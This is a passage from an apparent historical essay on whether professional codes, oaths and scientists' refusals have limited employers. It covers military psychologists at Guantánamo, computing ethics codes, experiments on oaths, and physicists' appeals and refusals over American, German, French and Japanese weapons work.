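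Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, were the first to refuse, when their association declared in 2006 that no psychiatrist should participate directly in interrogating detainees. *American Psychological Association and Detainee Interrogations* (Psychiatric Times) quotes a *New York Times* report that, little more than two weeks later, the Pentagon said it would try to use only psychologists to help interrogators. The military may not have done so. The psychiatric association's president later wrote to the defence secretary, Robert Gates, to protest that the military was still using psychiatrists, according to *Psychiatrists Protest Pentagon Interrogations* (UC Davis). A Pentagon spokeswoman answered that its rules did not violate professional guidelines.

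The psychologists' association was more accommodating. In 2015 it published an investigation it had commissioned from David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor. According to The Intercept (2018), he concluded that some of its leaders had collaborated with Bush administration officials to make sure the association's policies let psychologists take part in national security interrogations. Four prominent psychologists named in the report published a long rebuttal. If Hoffman was right, the association had the means to threaten its members' careers during the years of abuse, but its leaders used their influence to keep the work permissible. A profession's power to punish its members also gives employers a reason to seek its cooperation.

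In August 2015 the American Psychological Association's council voted 156 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations, the British Psychological Society reported. They could still advise on humane interrogation policy, and the ban did not cover ordinary police work. At sites that the United Nations considered in breach of international human rights law, such as Guantánamo, psychologists could work only for the detainees or an independent human rights group, unless they were treating American troops. This meant they could no longer treat detainees for the military. In the resolution, the council also asked the government to withdraw psychologists from the forbidden roles and offer them postings elsewhere, according to Just Security.

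The government complied within months. The Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy* reported that in December General John Kelly, whose command ran the prison, ordered psychologists out of nearly all work with detainees. They stopped observing interviews and advising on detainees' behaviour, and left the prison's mental health unit. A spokeswoman explained that Kelly would "not jeopardize them losing their credentials". Many states use the association's ethics code when they license psychologists.

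This explanation is more credible than most employers' accounts of their own decisions, because the Pentagon disliked the ban and had little reason to flatter the people behind it. In January 2016 the Pentagon asked the association to lift the ban, warning that it would harm recruitment, according to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. It also asked the association to confirm that the ban was a matter of policy and not "an ethical mandate". The Pentagon had evidently withdrawn the psychologists without being sure that their licences were in danger.

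According to Physicians for Human Rights, the association's members had already voted in 2008 to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violated international law, unless the psychologists worked for detainees or a human rights group. Seven years later, six psychologists at a time were still serving at Guantánamo. The 2015 ban may have worked better because psychologists feared for their licences or because of the publicity around the Hoffman report, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

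The withdrawal lasted for years. In August 2018 the association's council voted almost two to one against letting military psychologists return to treat the 40 remaining detainees, according to BuzzFeed News' *In A Shocking Vote, Psychologists Reject Plan To Allow Work*. But the Pentagon kept a role for psychologists elsewhere. In September 2019 it issued a general instruction providing for behavioural scientists to support detainee operations and interrogations. *Avoiding “Behavioral Drift” in DoD Detainee Operations* (Aftergood, 2019) described the instruction's stated purpose as discouraging and detecting abuse. The Department of the Army's *Behavioral Science Support Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2023) added detailed guidance for the same work. The general instruction shows that the military still wanted psychologists in interrogations, but not that they went back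 to Guantánamo.

The ban had a small and perhaps partly harmful effect on detainees. President Obama had already ended the harsh programmes in 2009, and by late 2015 the military said that it held only voluntary interviews at Guantánamo. Psychiatrists, nurses and Navy medics took over the detainees' treatment from psychologists. In 2006 it had been psychologists who stood in for psychiatrists. Military psychologists who wanted the ban relaxed argued that it cut detainees off from care.

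### Codes without a licence behind them

Programmers in the United States do not need a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The revised code applies to all computing professionals, including non-members, and offers what Communications of the ACM calls "aspirational guidance". But the ACM can expel only its own members, and programmers do not need to be members to get a job.

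The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) can similarly expel members who break its code, but it cannot stop them practising. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers, whose position is closer to that of doctors because state boards enforce rules of conduct that often resemble the society's code. The code's first rule is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Most American engineers never need a licence, though, since states generally exempt those who work for manufacturers and other industrial companies.

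A professional society can also do little for members who obey its code. In 1972 San Francisco's new rail system, BART, dismissed three engineers who had warned a member of its board that the automatic train controls were unsafe. When they sued, IEEE filed a brief arguing that an engineer's duty to protect the public should count as part of the employment contract. The engineers settled out of court, so the court never ruled on that argument.

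### What experiments on codes and oaths have found

A code might still work without punishment, by changing what its readers think they ought to do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked each participant to imagine starting as lead developer at a fictional company. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

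Everyone then read 11 vignettes, short descriptions of dilemmas at work. In each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during inspections than on the road. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

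The experiment had about 50 professionals in each group, so its result rules out a very large effect on these answers, but it would often have missed a difference smaller than about 25 percentage points. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to behave well. Among earlier studies in other fields, McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect.

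Vignettes also leave out most of what makes a refusal difficult. Participants reported what they would do, but they had no manager to persuade, no salary at stake, and no professional body that could punish them for choosing badly. An engineer might use a code mainly to justify a refusal to a manager or to find colleagues who will refuse together. A questionnaire that people answer alone cannot measure either use, or how an employer would respond.

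Experiments on oaths give slightly more encouraging results. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 British and American participants play a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths tested significantly raised compliance compared with no oath, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. So the wording matters, and many oaths may do very little.

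A more famous finding is no longer credible. In 2012 Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 members of the original team and others found no such effect in a direct replication with 1,235 people. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after outside analysts found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments. Even the sound result on oaths concerns private honesty over small sums, which is very different from telling an employer that you will not build its product.

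### Punishment or monopoly?

Doctors can lose their licence, but they also have a legal monopoly on certain tasks, which programmers lack. Much of their power over executions came from this monopoly. California could not use a prison guard to check on Morales because Judge Fogel had insisted on medical expertise. If he had accepted the warden, the two anaesthesiologists could have withdrawn without delaying the execution. North Carolina needed a doctor because a statute required one. At Guantánamo, no law reserved work in the mental health unit for psychologists, and the military replaced them within weeks.

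Tougher discipline would probably not, by itself, give the computing societies much power over employers. If the ACM expelled every member who worked on a certain weapon, the manufacturer could hire people who had never joined. Some civil engineers have more power because many public works need a licensed engineer's seal on the drawings, but an employer can ask another licensed engineer to seal them.

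Where the law does reserve a task for a profession, punishment matters because it can deter the few members who would otherwise be willing to do it. An execution takes only one or two doctors. In a state with 20,000 doctors, a voluntary pledge that 99 per cent of them kept would still leave the warden 200 to choose from. The North Carolina board's threat of punishment also applied to doctors who would not have kept such a pledge, including those who had no objection to the death penalty.

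## Did scientists' appeals and refusals change the American bomb programme?

No appeal or refusal by scientists between 1939 and 1952 is known to have changed a major American decision to build or use a nuclear weapon. In 1940 physicists kept important discoveries out of the journals, but this helped the American programme by hiding them from Germany. After the war, scientists helped persuade Congress to give control of atomic energy to a civilian commission instead of the army, and the commission then oversaw the building of the hydrogen bomb.

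### The attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in an atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split (or fission) released enough neutrons to cause further splits, there would be a chain reaction and possibly an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and lived in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on them.

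In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart traced this attempt to keep fission research secret through letters and interviews. In March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University found that fission releases neutrons, which they estimated at about two per fission. Fermi thought open publication was basic to scientific morality, and had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested secrecy. But he gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, outvoted him, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers.

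At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group was doing similar experiments. They proposed that scientists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The scheme resembled a conditional pledge, because Columbia was unlikely to withhold its results for long if Paris published. The leading British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

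The French refused, partly because Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle and his group could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy. If someone else published first, the French might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the discovery. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish, and Columbia gave up on secrecy soon afterwards.

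The next French paper estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart found that it led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and that official research programmes followed in both countries.

Physicists accepted secrecy more readily once the war had begun. In April 1940 an American admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing itself. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, proposing that authors send him papers on fission before publication. His committee would show the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers, and he expected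 to publish them eventually with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The arrangement came too late to stop a paper from Berkeley on the first step towards plutonium, which appeared on 15 June.

The most valuable secret was that carbon could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had discovered this. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the finding, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, made the same request. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart argues that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

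Other historians give the secret less weight. Mark Walker argues that German officials had reason to think purer graphite would work but considered it too expensive. In his account, the German army decided against an industrial effort in 1942 mainly because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Secrecy could also draw attention to the programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, inferred that there was a secret weapons project, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet one.

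Physicists largely kept the 1940 agreement to withhold results from publication until government secrecy rules replaced it. They feared the same enemy, a few editors controlled the journals, and authors kept credit for their discoveries. They also faced no opposition from an employer, as nobody in Washington wanted the results published.

### The appeals of 1945

Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the weapon, because they feared a German bomb. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had largely solved its main problems, according to CERN Courier, and its staff had begun to discuss what would come afterwards.

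That month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed an Interim Committee of top officials to recommend how to use the bomb (OSTI, *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*). On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). After Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, told his staff, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck wrote a reply.

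*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from the danger of an arms race. It warned that the basic science was widely known and that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.) It also argued that if the United States destroyed a city without warning, other countries would hardly trust its proposals to abolish such weapons. The report therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. If international control looked unlikely, it suggested, delaying even the demonstration might be better, so that rivals would start later.

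The report accepted that the United States could use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) blames Compton for the myth that the Chicago dissenters rejected any atomic attack on Japan, because he sent their documents to Washington with highly opinionated summaries.

The Interim Committee's own scientific advisers gave the opposite advice. The panel consisted of Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", which they said could save American lives. They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed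 with one another, and said that scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, on urban and industrial targets. Franck's arguments reached Stimson's office, where an assistant summarised them for him in a memorandum of 26 June, included in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. The committee also wanted President Truman to tell Stalin about the project, as did many scientists on both sides of the argument. On 24 July Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, but not that it was atomic.

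In July Compton had Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that 150 people voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
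| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make a public experimental demonstration but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could find support in the poll, since about 87 per cent of voters chose an option that allowed full military use and 83 per cent chose one that included a demonstration. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a city. Compton told the army that he favoured that option.

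In May, Szilard had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it to Truman. Szilard had meanwhile started a petition, and its first version went further than the final one. In the letter he sent with it, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis' crimes, and said that scientists on the project would have far less excuse for keeping silent.

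Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version of his *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July. Some accounts give 68 or 69 signatures, but the list of names has 70. The signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The petition was purely an appeal, as none of them promised to stop work.

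The petition reached few of the people who were building the bomb. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, many people were willing to sign before the military stopped its circulation, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Teller decided not to circulate it after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying such political pressure. Many people elsewhere on the project could not have made an informed decision to sign, because the army had not told them they were making a bomb.

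General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves. Groves did not forward it to Stimson's office until August, after the army had issued its 25 July order to bomb Japan. An assistant in Stimson's office filed the petition as secret. The museum concludes that neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, and Burr agrees about Truman, who was in Germany for the Potsdam conference.

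Delivering Szilard's petition faster would probably have made little difference. The officials who advised Truman had already considered and rejected a demonstration, and four prominent physicists had supported them. The Allies published surrender terms on 26 July, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. Officials had been drafting the terms since June, before Szilard began collecting signatures, so the terms were not a response to his petition, even if Truman may appear to have met its main condition. The published terms also did not mention the bomb or say whether Japan could keep its emperor.

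Signing the petition may have harmed some scientists' careers. The archive file that holds the petition also contains two lists that classify the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, thinks officials probably used these lists for retaliation. The museum reports that few signatories continued in weapons work after the war, though some left because of moral objections.

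### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. In a 1985 essay, he recalled Groves saying at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its own attempt to build a bomb, he asked to leave. He left on Christmas Eve, more than four months before Germany surrendered.

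*Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. A few others had refused to join, including Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission. Most of those who joined kept working. According to CERN Courier, Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos, said much later that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

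Rotblat never worked on nuclear weapons again, but his departure had no visible effect on the bomb programme. Los Alamos employed thousands of people and tested its first weapon less than seven months later. Security officers had wrongly suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so nobody else at the laboratory knew of his refusal or could follow his example.

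### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Teller and others pressed for an urgent programme to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that now ran the weapons laboratories, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers for advice.

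In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met to consider the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed an urgent programme to build it. Six wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, which might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested inviting other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. The committee still recommended making more fission bombs. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee, was abroad. He had written that he would need good arguments before he could recommend against the weapon.

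The advice against developing the hydrogen bomb had a much better chance of succeeding than Szilard's petition. It came from official advisers who were nearly unanimous, and most of the commissioners also opposed the weapon. Truman still decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead. According to people who were present, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

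Four days later, twelve physicists issued a public statement at a meeting in New York. They said that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, however righteous its cause, and asked the United States to declare that it would never use it first. The twelve included Pegram, Weisskopf and Merle Tuve, the head of the Washington group that had agreed to Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939. Truman made no such declaration. The statement was another appeal, since the physicists did not promise to refuse the work.

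One of the twelve, Hans Bethe, had already refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, and Teller tried to recruit him in October 1949. Bethe was tempted but declined after talking to friends, including Weisskopf. In February 1950 he told Los Alamos that he would keep helping with other weapons but not this one, and that he would reconsider if war came. The Korean War began that June. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that was likely to work, and Bethe joined the project and spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos. He later said that someone else would have done the work otherwise, and that he hoped to argue for disarmament from the inside. Fermi returned sooner. In the summer of 1950, less than a year after calling the bomb evil, he went to Los Alamos to calculate whether Teller's earlier design could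 work.

The refusals did make recruitment harder. In March 1950 Teller complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that physicists had been on a "honeymoon with mesons", meaning they preferred pure research to weapons. When John Wheeler set up a group at Princeton to help with the design, most of the senior physicists he approached turned him down, so he relied largely on students and recent graduates, who did useful work.

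Teller and Bethe disagreed about whether scientists' opposition delayed the hydrogen bomb. Teller believed that the United States could have had the bomb years earlier if leading scientists had supported it. Bethe answered that the project had lacked a workable idea, and that more people working on the old design would only have shown sooner that it was wrong. Bethe's account fits the dates better, since the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, about twenty months after Teller and Ulam described their design. But it is hard to rule out that more physicists would have found that design earlier.

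American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were already working on one before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested would have tested this, but Truman never proposed it.

### Did the scientists win anything later?

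The government's own records support the view that these statements failed. The Franck committee wanted a demonstration of the bomb, but Stimson's advisers considered and rejected one. The General Advisory Committee advised Truman to renounce the hydrogen bomb, but he ordered more work on it. The scientists' largest aim, international control of atomic energy, became American policy in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms.

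The strongest evidence that scientists had later influence concerns civilian control of atomic energy. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have let military officers help run atomic energy and threatened scientists with long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. A House committee held one day of hearings. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos protested, and the committee reopened the hearings so that critics, including Szilard, could testify. The scientists formed a national federation and lobbied for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman dropped his support for the War Department's version and in August 1946 signed McMahon's, which put a commission of five civilians in charge.

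Here scientists opposed the army's bill, the committee responded to their protest, and Congress passed an alternative that they supported. But they had powerful allies, as some of Truman's own officials disliked the army's bill and many senators and civic groups also wanted civilian control. Scientists were also divided, since Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton had at first supported the army's bill. The law still gave the military a formal role through a liaison committee, and it did not slow weapons production. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 800 in 1952.

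The earlier appeals contributed to this movement mostly through the people who wrote them. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) places the report in that journal's "pre-history". Rotblat's research in the 1950s showed that the government had understated the fallout from nuclear tests, and in 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and American scientists met. Gronlund accepts that the efforts of 1945 failed but credits these meetings with laying the groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests. That treaty also followed years of public anger about fallout, so it is weak evidence that the petition or the report succeeded.

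The appeals may also have done scientists some harm. The museum suggests that Szilard's petition added to the military's distrust of scientists, which led to the investigations of the 1950s. France removed Joliot-Curie from his government posts in 1950. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and its charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, sent the letter setting out the charges. He had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945.

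## Did physicists' refusals keep West Germany, France and Japan out of weapons work?

Physicists' refusals probably did not decide whether West Germany or France built nuclear weapons. Eighteen West German physicists refused to help more than two years after their country had promised its allies not to make such weapons. France dismissed the head of its atomic energy commission, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in 1950 and tested a bomb ten years later. Japanese scientists had more success with a narrower aim. After their national council objected in 2017 to a defence ministry research fund, university applications to the fund stayed low for about six years, but they have since risen to a record.

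Scientists in West Germany, France and Japan mostly refused weapons work before anyone had asked them to do it, whereas Rotblat and Bethe had refused to work on American weapons that their colleagues were already trying to build.

### The Göttingen declaration

In early April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told journalists that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were basically a further development of artillery. He thought the new West German army could not do without them. Several of the country's nuclear physicists had already protested privately to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. On 12 April eighteen scientists published a declaration that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had largely drafted.

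Four of the eighteen had Nobel prizes: Max Born, Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. The others were Fritz Bopp, Rudolf Fleischmann, Walther Gerlach, Otto Haxel, Hans Kopfermann, Heinz Maier-Leibnitz, Josef Mattauch, Friedrich-Adolf Paneth, Wolfgang Paul, Wolfgang Riezler, Fritz Strassmann, Wilhelm Walcher, Karl Wirtz and Weizsäcker. (One English translation wrongly lists Wolfgang Pauli instead of Paul.) Several of the eighteen had worked on Germany's uranium project during the war.

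Most of the declaration was an appeal. The physicists explained that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and that they knew no technical way to protect large populations. They argued that a small country like West Germany would be safest if it voluntarily gave up all nuclear weapons. They then pledged that none of them "would be ready in any way to take part" in producing, testing or using atomic weapons (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957, *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957*, English version). They promised to go on helping with the peaceful use of atomic energy, so the pledge did not require them to give up their field.

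Adenauer answered that the question was a matter of foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with physics, and that the signatories lacked the knowledge to judge it. Strauss reportedly told journalists that Hahn was an old fool who could not sleep for thinking of Hiroshima. But the government could not ignore some of the country's most famous scientists five months before an election. Kraus recounts in *Atomwaffen für die Bundeswehr?* that Adenauer received a delegation of five at the chancellery on 17 April.

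After several hours of talks, both sides agreed on a public statement. The government confirmed that West Germany would still not produce its own nuclear weapons, and said it therefore had no reason to ask German scientists to help develop any, which was the work the physicists had refused. This calmed the dispute without any concession from the government, which kept its plan to equip the army with American-made nuclear weapons.

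Adenauer's party still won an absolute majority in September 1957. The following year a mass movement called "Fight Nuclear Death" spread across the country, and the University of Göttingen regards the declaration as the signal for it. The Social Democrats and the trade unions backed the movement, and opinion polls showed large majorities against nuclear armament. Parliament nevertheless voted in March 1958 to give the army the most modern weapons available within NATO. That July the Federal Constitutional Court stopped two city-states from holding referendums on nuclear armament, and the movement soon faded.

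West German units then received missiles and aircraft that could deliver nuclear warheads, while American soldiers kept custody of them. The eighteen had wanted the country not to possess nuclear weapons, and formally it never did, but its forces trained to use them. German pilots still train to drop American nuclear bombs in a war.

### What kept West Germany from building a bomb?

West Germany never built a nuclear weapon, but the main difficulty with crediting the physicists is that Adenauer had promised in October 1954 that the country would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. He made the promise to win the consent of France and other neighbours who were nervous about German rearmament, and it became part of the treaties under which West Germany joined NATO in 1955. *Protest der Physiker*, a book about the physicists' declaration, notes that people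 usually remember the signatories as courageous heroes who faced up to their responsibility as scientists.

West Germany also depended on American troops and nuclear weapons for protection from the Soviet Union, and a secret German bomb would have put that protection at risk. These reasons would have applied just as strongly if the eighteen had stayed silent.

The 1954 promise did not cover possessing nuclear weapons or making them abroad. Strauss explored making them abroad after the declaration. In November 1957 he agreed with his French and Italian counterparts to cooperate secretly on nuclear weapons, and the following April the three ministers settled how to share the cost of a French uranium enrichment plant. It is uncertain how far Adenauer would have taken this. Charles de Gaulle ended the arrangement when he returned to power in France that summer, because he wanted a purely French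 bomb.

This episode is evidence against the view that the declaration kept West Germany out of weapons work. Seven months after the physicists' refusal, the defence minister was still looking for a way to get nuclear weapons, and he had found one that needed few German physicists because the French could do much of the work. The plan collapsed because of a decision in Paris.

The case that the declaration influenced later German opinion is stronger. The VDW (2024), an association of German scientists that several of the eighteen helped found in 1959, notes that the 1990 treaty on German unification made the renunciation they demanded binding, and describes that renunciation as part of the country's political identity. The declaration may well have contributed to that identity. But the treaty came 33 years after the declaration, when the four victors of the Second World War had to approve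 unification, and West Germany had already ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

Lorenz, who wrote a dissertation on the declaration's signatories, concludes that they acted together but had different motives, and calls them a "blocked elite". On the four tests, they kept their pledge, but this required little sacrifice because the government never asked them to break it. Their refusal might have delayed a national bomb programme if Adenauer had wanted one, because they included many of the people who would have had to train its staff.

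### France dismisses its high commissioner

Joliot-Curie had much more direct control over his country's nuclear research than the eighteen had over theirs. He had refused Szilard's request for secrecy in 1939. After the war he became the first high commissioner of the French atomic energy commission, in charge of its scientific work. He built France's first reactor, which started up in December 1948. In *France's Oppenheimer*, Sweet considers him the father of the country's atomic programme "for better or worse".

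In 1947, Joliot-Curie said he could eventually make an atom bomb if France wanted one, "But we don't want any" (quoted in Mairson, 2018). This was also the government's position, as France had told the United Nations in 1946 that its nuclear research was purely peaceful. His refusal caused no conflict while it matched official policy.

The conflict came from his politics. Joliot-Curie had secretly joined the Communist Party during the German occupation, and by 1950 he was leading an international campaign, with close ties to Moscow, to ban nuclear weapons. That April he told the party's congress that progressive and communist scientists "shall not give a jot of their science" to a war against the Soviet Union, according to AIP's *The End of the Curie Hold on French Science*. The prime minister, Georges Bidault, dismissed him the same month. Time reported that Bidault said Joliot-Curie's public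 statements and unreserved acceptance of the party's resolutions made it "impossible to maintain him" in the post. A few months later his wife, the physicist Irène Joliot-Curie, also lost her position as a commissioner.

France had no bomb programme in 1950 and nobody had asked the scientist to start one, so the evidence does not support the claim, sometimes made, that France dismissed him for refusing to build the bomb. His refusal was also selective, as he named one country that he would not help to fight. Even a Western government that wanted only power stations might have hesitated to leave him in charge of its nuclear research after he said this.

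His removal did make a bomb programme easier to start. In 1951 the government appointed Francis Perrin as high commissioner and put Pierre Guillaumat, a mining engineer with close ties to the state, in charge of the commission's administration. Perrin was not enthusiastic about a French bomb either, but he did not block one. The next year parliament approved a plan for reactors that could produce plutonium in quantity. In December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, authorised secret preparatory work on weapons, and the commission set up a department for it under a general.

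Some of the commission's staff petitioned against military work in the mid-1950s, but their appeals did not stop the programme. By then, the commission could hire engineers who had never worked under Joliot-Curie, and the army supplied people and money. In April 1958 another prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test early in 1960. The test took place in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, with a bomb more than four times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

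Joliot-Curie kept his pledge until he died in 1958. If he had still been in office in 1954, he could have refused to help and perhaps slowed the early planning, but Mendès France could then have dismissed him, as Bidault had. The ten years between his dismissal and France's first nuclear test were probably due more to the shortage of plutonium and hesitant governments than to any scientist's refusal.

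### Japan's Science Council turns a refusal into university rules

In Japan the refusal came from an institution, the Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議), which the government set up in 1949 to represent the country's scientists, many of whom had done research for the war. In 1950 the Council declared that scientists would never conduct research for the purpose of war. It repeated this in 1967, after news that the US Army had been paying for research at Japanese universities. The Council's *軍事的安全保障研究に関する声明* (2017), a statement on "research for military security", reproduces the wording of both declarations.

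The two declarations established an expectation that universities would avoid military funding. But neither was legally binding, and they did not keep Japan as a whole out of weapons work. Companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries supplied the armed forces throughout, and the defence ministry had its own research institutes.

The ministry challenged that expectation in 2015 by opening a fund for basic research that might be useful for defence. Any university, public institute or company could apply. The Council was alarmed because the fund clearly aimed to lead to future equipment and because officials from the ministry's procurement agency would monitor the research (新谷, 2020, *日本の大学における軍事的安全保障研究への取組と今後の課題*). In March 2017 the Council stated that it "inherited" the positions of 1950 and 1967. It asked universities to set up a review procedure for such projects but did not tell them to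 refrain from applying.

The Science Council of Japan (日本学術会議) could not punish a university that ignored its statement on military security research. About a year after issuing the statement, the Council had to send a questionnaire to 183 institutions to find out how they had responded, according to its *「軍事的安全保障研究に関する声明」についてのアンケート 結果報告* (2018).

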